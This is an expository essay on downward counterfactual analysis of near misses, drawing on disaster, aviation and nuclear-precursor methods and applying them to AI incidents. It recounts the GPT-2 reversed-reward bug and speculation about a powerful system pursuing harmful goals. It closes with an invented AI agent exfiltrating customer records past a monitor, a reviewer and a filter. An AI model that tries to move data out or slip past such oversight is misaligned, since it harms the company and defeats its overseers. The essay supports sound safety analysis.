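# Downward counterfactual analysis of AI near misses

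## What near misses and downward counterfactuals are

Downward counterfactual analysis is a way of studying events that could have turned out worse. The analyst starts from what happened, imagines a worse outcome, and asks how likely it was and what prevented it. Risk analysts who work for insurers have applied the method to earthquakes, storms and terrorist attacks. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power use similar methods under other names. The same questions apply when an artificial intelligence (AI) system does something dangerous but little harm follows.

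Suppose a driver looks down at her phone, runs a red light and hits nobody. This is a near miss, an event that did not cause a given harm but could have if a few circumstances had been different. A downward counterfactual is an imagined version of a past event that turns out worse than the real one. In this case, a pedestrian might have left the kerb two seconds earlier and been struck by the car. An upward counterfactual is an imagined version that turns out better. If the driver had broken a cyclist's leg, one example would be that she put the phone away and avoided the collision. The direction depends on the outcome, not on anyone's conduct. If nobody was hurt, imagining that the driver stopped at the light improves her driving but not the outcome. A harmless event therefore leaves an analyst very little to imagine except worse outcomes.

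The actual severity of the red-light run is zero. Its potential severity is how bad it could credibly have been, perhaps one death. "Credibly" rules out outcomes that depend on invented details, such as a school bus in the junction. A barrier is anything that stops an event from growing into harm. At the junction, the barriers include the pedestrian's glance before he steps out, the other cars' brakes, and the second or two when every light is red. For an AI system, a barrier might be a human reviewer, an access limit or an alarm.

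A threat model describes in general terms how a system could cause harm. It covers the source (a driver who is not looking), the steps (she misses the signal and enters the crossing while someone is on it, and neither of them reacts), the barriers and the outcome. Near misses are worth studying largely because analysts may be able to use them to correct a threat model. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the record of a US workshop across several hazardous industries, gives the example of an event that exposes a previously unknown way for a system to fail, which engineers can then add to their model of accident risk.

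The engineers at that workshop spoke of precursors. Here, a precursor is an event that completes part of a known path to an accident. The workshop's committee also included general conditions that precede accidents, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the word only for events above a set level of severity. One way to set that level is by the conditional probability of harm, which is the probability that an event would have ended in harm, given what had already failed. In the driver's case, the light had already failed to stop her, so what remains is the chance that someone would have been in her way. That chance is far higher than the chance that any one car journey ends in a death.

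### When an event counts as a near miss

The phrase "a few circumstances" is open to interpretation, and hospitals disagree about what counts as a near miss even though they have tried hard to define it. If the car brakes by itself and stops short of the pedestrian, some people would call that a near miss, and others would say that the safety system did its job. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety website, first defines a near miss as an event that spared the patient "only because of chance", but a few lines later it allows for "early detection or sheer luck". In its example, a nurse hands a man's pills to the other patient in the room, who sees that they are not his and says so. This could count as detection or luck, because the patient's alertness stopped the error, but nobody had planned on it, and a confused patient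 might have swallowed the pills.

The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) defines a near miss broadly, as an error that could have harmed the patient but did not, whether because of chance, prevention or mitigation. The US military health service's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (Health.mil, 2023) defines it more narrowly, as an event that never reached the patient. It calls an event that reached the patient but did no harm a "no-harm event". If a patient takes someone else's pills and is unharmed, that is a near miss under the National Academies' definition and a no-harm event under the military's.

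European aviation law offers a better way to handle events in which a safeguard worked, because it grades them instead of admitting or excluding them. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020), authorities score each reported event by the "worst likely accident outcome" and how close the event came to it, not by what actually happened. The assessor first picks a letter for severity, from E for minor injuries up to X for an accident that could kill more than 100 people. The assessor then finds which of eight listed barriers stopped the event and adds its weight to the weights of any working barriers still behind it. Sound design has a weight of 5 and a warning system 3. The lowest weight, 1, goes to a late recovery and to a category that includes "providence".

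Suppose two airliners nearly collide on a runway, with more than 100 lives at stake. If a warning system alerted a crew in time, and a late recovery and some luck were still available behind it, the barrier weights add up to 5, which gives a score of X3, "elevated risk". If every barrier failed and only luck kept the aircraft apart, the sum is 1 and the score is X1, "high risk". The regulation also assigns a number to each score so that authorities can add events together: 1,000 for X3 and 100,000 for X1. If good design had stopped the problem at the outset, with every later barrier intact, the number would be 0.001. These numbers are a convention for comparing events across countries, not measured frequencies. But the scheme offers a usable definition, in which an event that a safeguard stopped is a near miss to the extent that little else stood behind the safeguard, or that the safeguard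 could easily have failed.

A success can be a very near miss by that standard. In December 1994, Algerian hijackers planned to destroy the Eiffel Tower with a passenger jet. French intelligence learned of the plan from an informant, and commandos stormed the plane. Everyone involved in stopping the plot did what they were supposed to do. Woo (2017) still counts it as close in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, because so much depended on one informant. Woo puts the chance of the informant failing at 10% or more but gives no source for the figure.

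Real events often mix chance and design, which may be why PSNet's definition shifts between the two. When terrorists attacked the In Amenas gas plant in Algeria in January 2013, they meant to set off a massive explosion. A stray bullet cut the power, and the plant shut itself down because engineers had built it to do so when the power failed. Few people would deny that the plant came close to exploding, but Woo points out that insurers' records list the attack as a hostage crisis and not as an industrial disaster.

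Luck also makes a safety record look better than it is. *Counterfactual Volcano Hazard Analysis* (Woo, 2013) illustrates this with a die rolled once a month, where a six means disaster. The chance of a year without a six is 11%. Someone who counted only disasters could not tell such a year from one in which nobody rolled the die.

The definition is hardest to apply when an event did terrible harm but could have done far more. At 11.56 am on Saturday, 25 April 2015, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck the Gorkha region of Nepal and killed about 9,000 people. Woo (2019), in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, calls it a near miss for mass deaths among schoolchildren, although it would not be a near miss under any of the hospital definitions. The earthquake wrecked some 26,000 classrooms, which could have held half a million pupils, but Saturday is the one day of the week when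 all Nepal's schools close. Woo estimates that with only one death in each wrecked classroom, the toll among children might have passed 25,000. In the late 1990s, Nepal's National Society for Earthquake Technology had predicted 29,000 deaths among pupils, teachers and staff if a severe earthquake struck the Kathmandu Valley during school hours.

Woo estimates a chance of about 20% that such an earthquake would happen while children were in class. This is consistent with a school week of six six-hour days, which takes up 21% of the week. The death tolls are much less certain because they depend on guesses about how many people die when a classroom collapses.

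An event is a near miss only in relation to a particular worse outcome. The Gorkha earthquake was a catastrophe compared with an ordinary Saturday, but a near miss compared with the collapse of full schools. If the red-light run happened at three in the morning on an empty road, it was perhaps a near miss for a collision with a lone taxi, but not for a ten-car pile-up. To imagine the taxi collision, an analyst has to change only when the taxi arrived, whereas the pile-up requires inventing the traffic as well. Two people who disagree about whether an event was a near miss may have different outcomes in mind. The aviation rules avoid this disagreement by requiring the assessor to choose a type of accident from a fixed list before looking at any barrier.

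People seem to use the word "almost" in a similar way. In experiments reported in *Understanding "almost"* (Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, 2016), people said that something had almost happened when a small change to the event that mattered causally would have brought it about. No definition specifies how small the change must be. *Understanding Accident Precursors* (Tamuz, 2004), a paper from the National Academy of Engineering's workshop, refers only to "slightly different circumstances".

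### A short history of the idea

The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word "counterfactual" in 1947 for conditional statements whose first half is false, such as "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, only philosophers studied such statements until roughly the 1980s, when psychologists began to ask how people imagine alternatives to what happened.

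Much of that work goes back to Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, a technical report that became a book chapter the following year. They proposed that people judge how likely an event is, or how close it came to happening, by mentally simulating it and noticing how easily the simulation produces it. In their best-known example, two travellers reach the airport 30 minutes late for different flights. One is told that his plane left on time, and the other that his left five minutes ago. Both had expected to miss their flights, yet 96% of the students who answered thought the second man would be more upset. He can more easily imagine having caught his flight.

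In another of their stories, a Mr Jones brakes at an amber light that he could have driven through, waits, sets off on green, and dies when a drugged teenager's truck hits his car. Students completed the sentence "If only..." on behalf of the family. When Jones had taken an unusual route home, many of them changed it to his usual one, and when he had left work early, they were more likely to change the time he left. None wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds sooner. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people undo events by restoring what is normal and hardly ever by changing an arbitrary quantity such as the exact time. This is a problem for anyone who studies near misses, because people don't think unprompted of the small changes, such as two seconds at a junction or one day in Nepal, that separate the harmless version from the deadly one.

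Psychologists then sorted counterfactuals into upward ones, which imagine a better outcome, and downward ones, which imagine a worse one. In *The Mental Simulation of Better and Worse Possible Worlds* (1993), Markman, Gavanski and colleagues had people play computer blackjack. Every player won five dollars, but the experimenters presented the result as a win to some, a loss to others and neutral to the rest. Players who saw a loss produced more upward counterfactuals and fewer downward ones. Players who expected another round also favoured upward counterfactuals, and were less satisfied. The researchers concluded that upward counterfactuals prepare people for the future, while downward ones comfort them. Later research qualified this conclusion, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, because some downward counterfactuals bring no relief. Still, if imagining a worse outcome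 mainly makes people feel better, it is an odd method for safety analysis.

Researchers who study organisations took up the subject because they lacked data. Airlines and nuclear plants have too few accidents to learn much by counting them. "Learning from samples of one or fewer", a 1991 paper by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, addressed this problem. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2022), it suggested treating a rare event as a detailed story instead of a single data point, and letting people with different expertise interpret it. The paper's suggestions also covered near misses, which give an organisation that has never had a major accident "small histories" (a phrase the National Academy of Engineering quotes from the paper), or fragments of what it would experience in one.

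Tamuz later described a case in which such fragments contained a real warning. Analysts at the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. This information did not reach the right officials at the aviation regulator, and nobody acted until wake turbulence had led to several accidents.

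In risk analysis the idea comes mainly from Gordon Woo of Risk Management Solutions, which models catastrophes for insurers. Woo was already arguing in 2013 that analysts should treat the past as one of many ways in which events could have gone. In a fuller paper, which Woo dates to 2016 but the journal dates to January 2017, Woo proposed asking of each past event what change would have pushed it towards disaster and how likely that change was. The paper also brought the psychologists' term "downward counterfactual" into the study of extreme risks. Woo argues that analysts neglect the worse versions of events unless someone makes them look, because nine out of ten counterfactual thoughts are upward, according to a psychologist's estimate from 1997. The experiment with blackjack players suggests that the proportion is less fixed than that, since it changed with how the experimenters presented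 the result.

Woo claims that a deliberate search for worse versions would have revealed some famous surprises in advance, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. But Woo constructed those searches after the disasters, knowing where each had to end. Kahneman and Tversky had already hypothesized that a single plausible story leading to an outcome is enough to make people think the outcome likely, though they said that research was lacking. The pilots' reports about the 757 are evidence on the other side, because there the warning came before the accidents. These examples leave open whether imagining worse outcomes teaches something true about risk or only feels instructive.

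## How a worse version of a past event is constructed

To build a downward counterfactual, an analyst lists what could have gone differently in a real event, changes one of those things for the worse and works out what would have followed. She then starts again from the worse version. Woo illustrates the first steps with the fire that swept the hills east of San Francisco Bay in October 1991, killing 25 people and destroying more than 3,800 homes. The size of such a fire depends on the number of new ignitions, the wind and the capacity of the fire crews. A new ignition on the second morning and a hot, dry wind overwhelmed the crews, who contained the fire only when the wind changed, so the wind is the obvious thing to alter. Woo puts the chance that the hot, dry wind would have lasted another half-day at a few per cent, and in that case the crews might have lost control completely.

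### Woo's search

In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, Woo turns these steps into a systematic search. The analyst looks for a change that would have made the loss perhaps 10% greater, then for one that would have made it greater still, and stops when she can't find another plausible change. Woo prefers to do this with a group around a table, like a Victorian parlour game, because some people are much better than others at imagining credible disasters. Players take turns suggesting a change that raises the loss, and anyone who is stuck passes.

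A workshop of 28 people from six countries first tried this in Singapore in August 2019. One event they discussed was the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck the coast of Ecuador in April 2016. They settled on two main ways it could have been worse, neither of which involved a stronger earthquake. Bridges that the rescuers needed might have failed, or the government might not have called in the army. Calling in the army was controversial because a military junta had once ruled Ecuador. But without the army's air ambulances and other resources, the rescue would have gone much less smoothly, and a big aftershock could have caught more people.

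Most of the changes Woo considers are to an event's timing, its location, the energy it released or the decisions people made. The Nepal earthquake is an example of timing, because it struck on a Saturday, when the schools were empty. Hurricane Irma is an example of location, because in September 2017 it was heading for Miami but veered away and came ashore on Florida's west coast. *Reimagining history* (2017), a report Woo co-wrote for the Lloyd's insurance market in London, puts the expected insurance claims from Irma at $35 billion to $55 billion and quotes an estimate of $150 billion for a direct hit on Miami. An example of energy is the 1999 Kocaeli earthquake in Turkey, which killed 17,000 people. Woo thinks the toll might have tripled if the rupture had continued west past Istanbul.

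Two rainy seasons in Thailand show how much can depend on a decision. About as much rain fell on the Chao Phraya river basin in 1995 as in 2011, but in 1995 two dams held back much of the water. In 2011, the operators kept the dams' water levels high before and during the rainy season. By late September the dams were full, and the operators had to release vast amounts of water downstream. The flood killed hundreds of people and caused about $46 billion in direct economic damage. Woo argues that an analyst in 1995 could have identified the risk of this disaster by imagining the same rain with the dams already full.

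Woo's most detailed example begins with an earthquake off Sumatra in 1833, whose tsunami mostly ran out into the open ocean south of India. In 1999, geologists published evidence from coral that the earthquake had been larger than people thought, with a magnitude between 8.8 and 9.2. Woo imagines an analyst who reads their paper that year. She takes the top of the range, then moves the rupture about 1,000 kilometres northwest, because an earthquake in 1861 broke the same fault zone further in that direction. From there the tsunami reaches Thailand, Sri Lanka and southeast India. The Indian Ocean has no tsunami warning system in 1999, and the death toll is catastrophic. This is very close to what happened on 26 December 2004, when a tsunami killed 230,000 people.

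Scientists had described part of this chain three months before the disaster, when they published an earthquake hazard model that treated the Sumatran fault zone as a single source capable of magnitude 9.2. But they were studying how hard the ground would shake, as is usual in such work, and didn't consider tsunamis.

### Why the record of real events is not enough

Woo's main reason for constructing worse versions of past events is that the real past is partly luck. Lloyd's demonstrates this with a hurricane simulation. The modellers assumed that they knew exactly how often hurricanes of each kind strike, generated 110 years of storms, and repeated this 1,000 times. In 95% of these histories, the average yearly loss was between 69% and 142% of the true figure. The number of category 5 storms that made landfall averaged 4.4, but anything from one to ten was consistent with the model. An insurer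 who had seen one such storm in that time would think the coast much safer than an insurer who had seen ten, although the danger was the same.

After record rain flooded southeast England in the winter of 2013–14, climate scientists used a climate model to simulate the period from 1981 to 2015 many times. According to Woo, they found a 7% chance in any winter that at least one month would break the existing rainfall record. Although the flood had no precedent in the records, planners would have been unwise to expect a long run of winters without such a flood.

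Loss records are also short, and they leave out events that almost caused a loss. A standard catalogue of the world's volcanoes, published in 1994, listed only one event for the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, an eruption in 1630. It omitted three periods of unrest since the 1890s, any of which might have led to an eruption. When the volcano erupted in 1995, the event was a widespread surprise.

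Lloyd's also has a more practical reason. Company directors may not believe an abstract scenario about the future, but they can more easily follow a story about a real event that could have gone worse. This is an advantage, but it also makes a bad counterfactual more persuasive.

The search can only start from a recorded event. Woo concedes that an analyst who did not know about the 1833 earthquake could not have reached the 2004 tsunami this way.

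Unlike Woo's searches, one counterfactual came before the disaster it described. In September 2004, Hurricane Ivan moved towards New Orleans, and forecasters at one stage gave it a 25% chance of staying on course, but it turned away. Later that year the sociologist Shirley Laska published *What if Hurricane Ivan Had Not Missed New Orleans?*, which Woo cites for its dire forecasts of flooding. Her counterfactual was a good guide to the danger, but the flood defences still failed when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005.

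### Two worked examples

The Lloyd's report applies the method to dozens of events, often in a single paragraph. One of the simplest is the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, when a tsunami came over the plant's defences and the damaged reactors released radioactive material. The wind blew most of it out to sea. The report changes only the wind, which in its version blows inland and spreads the contamination more widely. Woo's employer had looked at wind data for the area and found a "significant chance" of the wind blowing inland.

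The earthquake, the wave and the release stay as they were, and only the wind changes. This is a very small change, since winds shift from day to day and nobody at the plant controlled them. Lloyd's does not say how likely the change was, how much land would have been contaminated or how many people would have been harmed. To answer those questions, an analyst would have to trace the plume for each likely wind, find out who lived beneath it, and estimate how many of them would have left or stayed indoors in time.

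The second example is a theft in February 2016, when hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out $951 million. The Fed had paid $101 million when its security system refused a payment to a bank on Jupiter Street in the Philippines, because Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker on a sanctions watch-list. A check meant to enforce sanctions had stopped the rest of the theft by coincidence. If the Philippine bank had been on a different street, the thieves might have taken a further $850 million.

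The $850 million is best read as an upper limit. A spelling mistake in one of the requests separately saved $20 million, which suggests that the sanctions list was not the only thing that could stop the thieves. Anyone who claims they would have taken the full amount has to explain why nothing else would have stopped the remaining orders.

### Turning the search into a model

Woo's instructions do not specify which changes are acceptable, which leaves a lot to judgement. A computer that tried every possible change could also run for a very long time. *Modeling Downward Counterfactual Events* (Lin and colleagues, 2020) adds explicit rules for both problems.

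One motivating example is the 1971 earthquake in San Fernando, California, which killed 64 people. It badly damaged a dam whose reservoir held 3.6 billion gallons of water. A year earlier, the reservoir had held 6.5 billion gallons. If the earthquake had struck then, the dam might have failed, and a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, put the possible death toll at between 71,600 and 123,400.

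The analyst first chooses a past event and records its circumstances and the harm it did. She then decides which changes are acceptable. The strictest rule forbids any change that makes the event less probable, while a looser rule allows the probability to fall by a set amount. She also decides in advance when to stop, for example when the harm passes a certain threshold. She then makes an acceptable change and runs the model. She keeps the change if the result is worse than the last version she accepted, and otherwise tries a different one. She continues adding changes in this way until she reaches the stopping point.

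Lin and colleagues sort the possible changes into ten kinds. These include Woo's four, as well as events that trigger other events, events that happen to coincide, political conditions and the number of people in harm's way. They chose Singapore for their case studies because it has had few disasters to learn from. They had counted 39 disasters since 1950, while a leading international database lists only nine.

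| Past event | What the analyst may change | Harm measured | When the search stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake, 1922 | Place, and time by decades | Shaking in Singapore | Shaking exceeds the building standard, e.g. 4.5% of gravity on one type of soil |
| Collapse of the Hotel New World, 1986 | Time, by hours | Deaths | At the deadliest hour |
| Eruption of Mount Pinatubo, 1991 | Time, by hours; removal of a coinciding event | Volcanic ash at Changi airport | Ash reaches 0.004 grams per cubic metre, a limit for flying |
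| Tropical Cyclone Vamei, 2001 | Place, with nearly the same probability | Locations affected | The storm reaches Singapore |
| Smoke haze, 2013 | Time, by years, to find a coinciding event | Area of fires | An unexpected kind of hazard appears |

The stopping points make the results easier to use. An airport manager needs to know whether a small change to a real eruption would have closed her runways, but may not care about the worst eruption imaginable. The strict rule on probability also guards against a common fault in such stories, where each step seems reasonable but the final outcome is extremely unlikely.

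However, because the procedure keeps a change only if it immediately increases the harm, it can miss disasters that happen only when two things go wrong together. Suppose a factory has a main alarm and a spare. If the analyst removes the spare from a day on which the main alarm worked, nothing gets worse, so she discards the change. If she then removes the main alarm, the spare works and again nothing gets worse. She finds the disaster only if she removes both in the same step. This matters for any system with several barriers, including most carefully protected AI systems.

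### Telling a useful counterfactual from a story

Woo recommends counterfactuals, but the historian E. H. Carr dismissed them as "parlour games", complaining that people choose whichever turning point suits them and then make up what follows. Political scientists have tried to answer this complaint with rules. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin published a set in 1996, which Lebow revised in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000) and Levy in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015). Their examples come mostly from wars and crises, but several of the rules work just as well for disasters.

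A good counterfactual makes small changes and specifies them. Levy's favourite example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, which was more likely to fail than to succeed. The counterfactual still has to specify how it failed, because Austria might have reacted differently if the gunman had missed the archduke and killed only his wife than if nobody had fired. A bad example is the claim that the Cold War would not have happened if the Soviet Union had been a democracy. Anything that could have made the country democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could isolate the effect of democracy.

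A story that starts with a small change can still be unlikely if it depends on many steps. Lebow imagines that if Mozart had lived to 65, he would have founded a new artistic style, which would have restrained romanticism and then nationalism, preventing the world wars and the Holocaust. If each step has a 50% chance, a chain of five steps has about a 3% chance, and a chain of eight has about a 0.4% chance.

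Woo's series of changes leading to the attacks of 11 September 2001 does well on this test until the last step. It starts with an EgyptAir pilot who took off from New York in October 1999 and deliberately crashed into the Atlantic. Woo first moves the crash close to the coast, where it also kills people in boats, and then to the New York borough of Queens. Finally, the pilot turns back and flies into a Manhattan skyscraper. The earlier changes affect only where the aircraft came down, but the last one gives the pilot a different plan. That is a much bigger change than the short distance from Queens to Manhattan suggests, though it is not absurd, since the Algerian hijackers of 1994 had such a plan for the Eiffel Tower.

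Known causes must also be able to produce the imagined outcome, and the assumptions must be consistent with each other. The Sumatran example passes this test, even though it moves an earthquake 1,000 kilometres, because geologists had good reason to think that the fault could break in the new location. The economist Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways because engineers would have invented cars sooner. His argument fails the test because, as the philosopher Jon Elster pointed out, people who knew enough to build cars would also have known enough to build railways.

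This test is easier to apply to some subjects than others. Lebow objects that the study of international relations has no generally accepted laws to check a counterfactual against. The physics of tsunamis is well understood, so the Sumatran story is easier to check than any story about what a prime minister would have done.

A worse version of a past event should include people's reactions, which are easy to forget. When the historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker imagine a Spanish victory over England in 1588, they also ask what the English would have done next. They conclude that Spain would probably have conquered the country, but that the English would have driven the Spanish out fairly soon because the next king of Spain was a much weaker ruler.

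Lebow's own account of the First World War does worse. He argues that if the archduke had lived, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a defensive strategy by 1917, making war less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have foreseen this and had every reason to start a war before it was too late. In a disaster, the people who react often act as barriers, so a story about radioactive dust blowing inland is incomplete until it accounts for the officials who would have ordered an evacuation.

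The last test is to compare a counterfactual with its rivals. In January 2009, an airliner hit a flock of geese after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York, lost power and came down safely on the Hudson River. Lloyd's recounts that investigators used flight simulators to test whether the captain could have returned to the airport. Pilots who turned back at once reached the nearest runway, but a turn 35 seconds later ended in a crash. The delayed turn is the fairer comparison because a real crew needs time to understand what has happened. This is an upward counterfactual, but the same test applies to downward ones.

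The historian Niall Ferguson's counterfactual about the First World War is poorly constructed. He suggests that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, even for a few weeks, Europe could have become something like today's European Union. British ministers at the time expected a German victory to be disastrous for Britain. According to Lebow, Ferguson doesn't explain how a German victory could have led to a peaceful and willing union, so readers have no reason to prefer his version to the ministers'.

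Lebow does not think that tests like these can prove a counterfactual true. They can only weed out the poor ones.

### When the imagined change is a stronger AI

When an AI system fails harmlessly, people often ask what would have happened if the system had been more capable. It is unclear whether that is a question about the past, a problem that mostly does not arise with storms and earthquakes.

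In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs but do little else, to produce text that people would rate highly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes how a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favoured the text people liked least. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a second term, meant to keep the writing close to ordinary language, and the model stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to anything sexually explicit, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only when the training had finished.

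An analyst can make this event worse by changing the circumstances but not the model. She might imagine that the team put the model online without reading anything it wrote. That is unlikely, and the owners would probably have switched the model off as soon as they noticed it was generating obscene text. Or she might imagine that the raters had been told to mark down something less conspicuous, such as small factual errors. The faulty model might then have passed a quick inspection and stayed in use for longer. Neither version is a catastrophe, because GPT-2 could not do very much.

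Later, people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI speculated about the same bug in a far more powerful system. If its designers had tried to teach it what people value, a reversed sign might make it pursue whatever people most want to avoid, which could be worse than pursuing a goal unrelated to people. This counterfactual changes the system's capability, and almost all of the imagined harm comes from that change.

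As a claim about 2019, this fails the test of small changes because no such system existed. To put one in OpenAI's offices that night, an analyst would have to invent the research that led to it and the precautions its owners would have taken, much as imagining a democratic Soviet Union requires inventing a new history of Russia. Levy and Lebow call such changes "miracle" counterfactuals. They think these can help work out what a theory implies or draw attention to a neglected question. But they are not evidence that a disaster nearly happened, and the GPT-2 bug was not a near miss for a catastrophe.

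The same story makes more sense as a forecast of whether anything would stop this mistake if a developer made it while training a powerful system. That depends on whether such bugs still get into training, whether anyone would notice in time, whether a system with a reversed reward would remain competent, and how developers have reacted since Ziegler and colleagues described the bug. The reasoning is much the same as for a counterfactual, and Levy points out that predicting what would have followed from an imagined change is as hard as predicting the future. But a forecaster also has to guess the equivalent of facts that an analyst of the 2019 bug already knows, such as what the code did, what instructions the raters had and who was asleep.

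Disaster researchers sometimes mix what might have happened with what could still happen, without saying so. Lin and colleagues allow an analyst to rerun an old tsunami with the sea level projected for the future. A Lloyd's report does something closer to the AI case. It imagines a far more transmissible strain of MERS, a respiratory disease first identified in 2012 that killed about a third of reported patients but did not pass easily between people. The report describes this strain as one that "could emerge", although most of its other examples are about what might have happened.

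Such a forecast can still be worth making. Woo and Johnson claim in *Stochastic Modeling of Possible Pasts to Illuminate Future Risk* that attention to how much worse MERS could have been in 2015 would have prepared the world better for COVID-19. This is plausible, though COVID-19 came from a different coronavirus, and the claim is itself an upward counterfactual. Testing it would require specifying which governments would have paid attention and what they would have done.

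An analyst can substitute a more capable model and still have a counterfactual if the company had that model ready and could have used it in the same test. The substitution changes a decision that somebody could have made, and Lin and colleagues count the choice to deploy a technology among the ordinary kinds of change. Ferguson would allow only alternatives that people demonstrably considered at the time, but a written plan to test the stronger model the following week would meet even that standard. If the stronger model did not yet exist, the analyst is making a forecast. She should report it separately from the original event's potential severity, which was low for the GPT-2 bug.

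## How probabilities are put on the outcome that did not happen

After constructing a credible worse version of an event, an analyst still has to estimate how likely it was. Woo's probabilities are often informed guesses, such as the chance that the French informant would have failed. Nuclear engineers have calculated probabilities since 1979 from records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. People who investigate AI incidents have almost no such records.

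### How nuclear regulators score an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs a programme that searches power plants' reports for precursors of core damage, which roughly means that a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to melt. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) traces the programme to a committee that urged the NRC in 1978 to make more use of operating records. The NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered severe core damage.

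The programme has unusually good data. US law requires plants to report every failure of a safety function, NRC inspectors work at each plant, and the penalties for hiding something are severe. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a national laboratory fully reviews 100 to 200 reports a year and discards about 85% of them, and NRC analysts examine the rest.

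An analyst begins by placing the event on an event tree, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and splits each time a safety system has to act, with one branch for success and one for failure. Suppose a nuclear plant loses power from the grid. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel still gives off heat, so pumps have to keep water flowing. If the diesel generators start, the pumps run and the core is safe. If they don't, a steam-driven pump may cool the core for a while, and the operators may restore power in time. The core is damaged only if all of these fail.

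The analyst then marks what failed in the real event and gives every other branch a probability. *An interpretation of accident precursor data*, a conference paper from the NRC, sets out how to assign the probabilities. If a system failed, the analyst estimates the chance that the crew would not have got it working again in time. For failures that could have happened but did not, she uses their ordinary probabilities, so a generator that started on the day is still given its usual chance of failing to start. She then multiplies the probabilities along each path to core damage and adds the results. The total is the conditional probability of harm, which the NRC calls the conditional core damage probability.

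When equipment is broken but nothing happens that requires it, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In one of the NRC's examples, a diesel generator fails its monthly test and turns out to have been useless since the previous one. For five days of that month, the plant's other generator was out of service for maintenance, so neither generator was available. Nobody would have noticed this at the time, and an analyst finds the near miss only by comparing the dates.

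The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its probability of leading to core damage was at least one in a million, although the threshold is higher at some plants for events that began with a reactor shutdown. A precursor is "important" if the probability was at least one in 10,000 and "significant" if it was at least one in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

Some scores explicitly consider what would have happened if the event had come at a different time. In September 1979, Hurricane David dropped a cable across a transformer's lines at the St. Lucie plant in Florida. The plant lost its outside power and one of its backup generators failed to start, but the reactor was already in cold shutdown. The analysts assumed a 75% chance that the same thing could have happened while the reactor was running, and put the probability of core damage at 0.3%. They changed the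 timing, as one does when moving the Nepal earthquake to a school day, but they also had failure rates for what would have followed.

### Davis-Besse in 1977 and 2002

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a valve and reduced the water in one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened nine times and then stuck open, which let cooling water escape. The NRC's list of significant precursors gives this event a one in 1,000 probability of leading to core damage, the lowest that qualifies for the list.

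Eighteen months later, a loss of feedwater and a stuck-open relief valve led to the accident at Three Mile Island. Devanney writes in *A Little Background* that the reactors at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island were nearly identical. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a first-person account from Atomic Insights, describes the writer's disbelief on realising from television reports that staff at Three Mile Island had not known what happened at Davis-Besse.

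The score itself could not have warned anyone, because the programme did not yet exist in 1977. One in 1,000 may have been far too low, but Three Mile Island is weak evidence of that, because it was a single accident and the figure applies to one day at one plant. Davis-Besse was new and still working up to full power, so its fuel probably gave off less heat than that of a plant in full operation. The figure does not give the chance that a similar fault would end badly at another plant, which mattered more to the owners of Three Mile Island.

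Sattison also criticises the programme, saying that the urgency after Three Mile Island led its analysts to concentrate on how close each event had come to core damage and to neglect how often each kind of event occurred. Sattison recommends ranking precursors by both severity and frequency. A valve that sticks every few months deserves attention even if each occasion is fairly safe.

The second case began in February 2002 with the discovery that nozzles in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor vessel had cracked and leaking coolant had corroded the steel. If the lid had given way, cooling water would have poured out, and emergency pumps would have had to collect it from a sump and return it to the core. But the plant had other faults, which were found on various dates. Debris could have clogged the sump's screen, and the high-pressure pumps might have deteriorated while recirculating the water.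 The plant therefore had a fault that could have started an accident at the same time as it had faults in the equipment for stopping one.

The NRC put the increase in the probability of core damage at six in 1,000. No later event in its list, which runs to July 2024, has reached the threshold for a significant precursor. An analyst who looked only at the lid would have underestimated the danger. The NRC's ordinary inspection process might have encouraged this because it usually assesses one failing at a time, whereas the precursor programme assesses all known faults together.

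### Multiplying the barriers

If the remaining barriers are independent, the conditional probability of harm is the product of their failure probabilities:

P(harm | event) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that the first remaining barrier fails, p₂ the probability that the second fails, and so on. The barriers are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the others fail.

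In an invented example, an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) tries to send a company's customer records to an outside server. An automatic monitor misses 10% of such attempts, a human reviewer approves 20% of those she sees, and a network filter lets 5% through. The probability that the records leave the company is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

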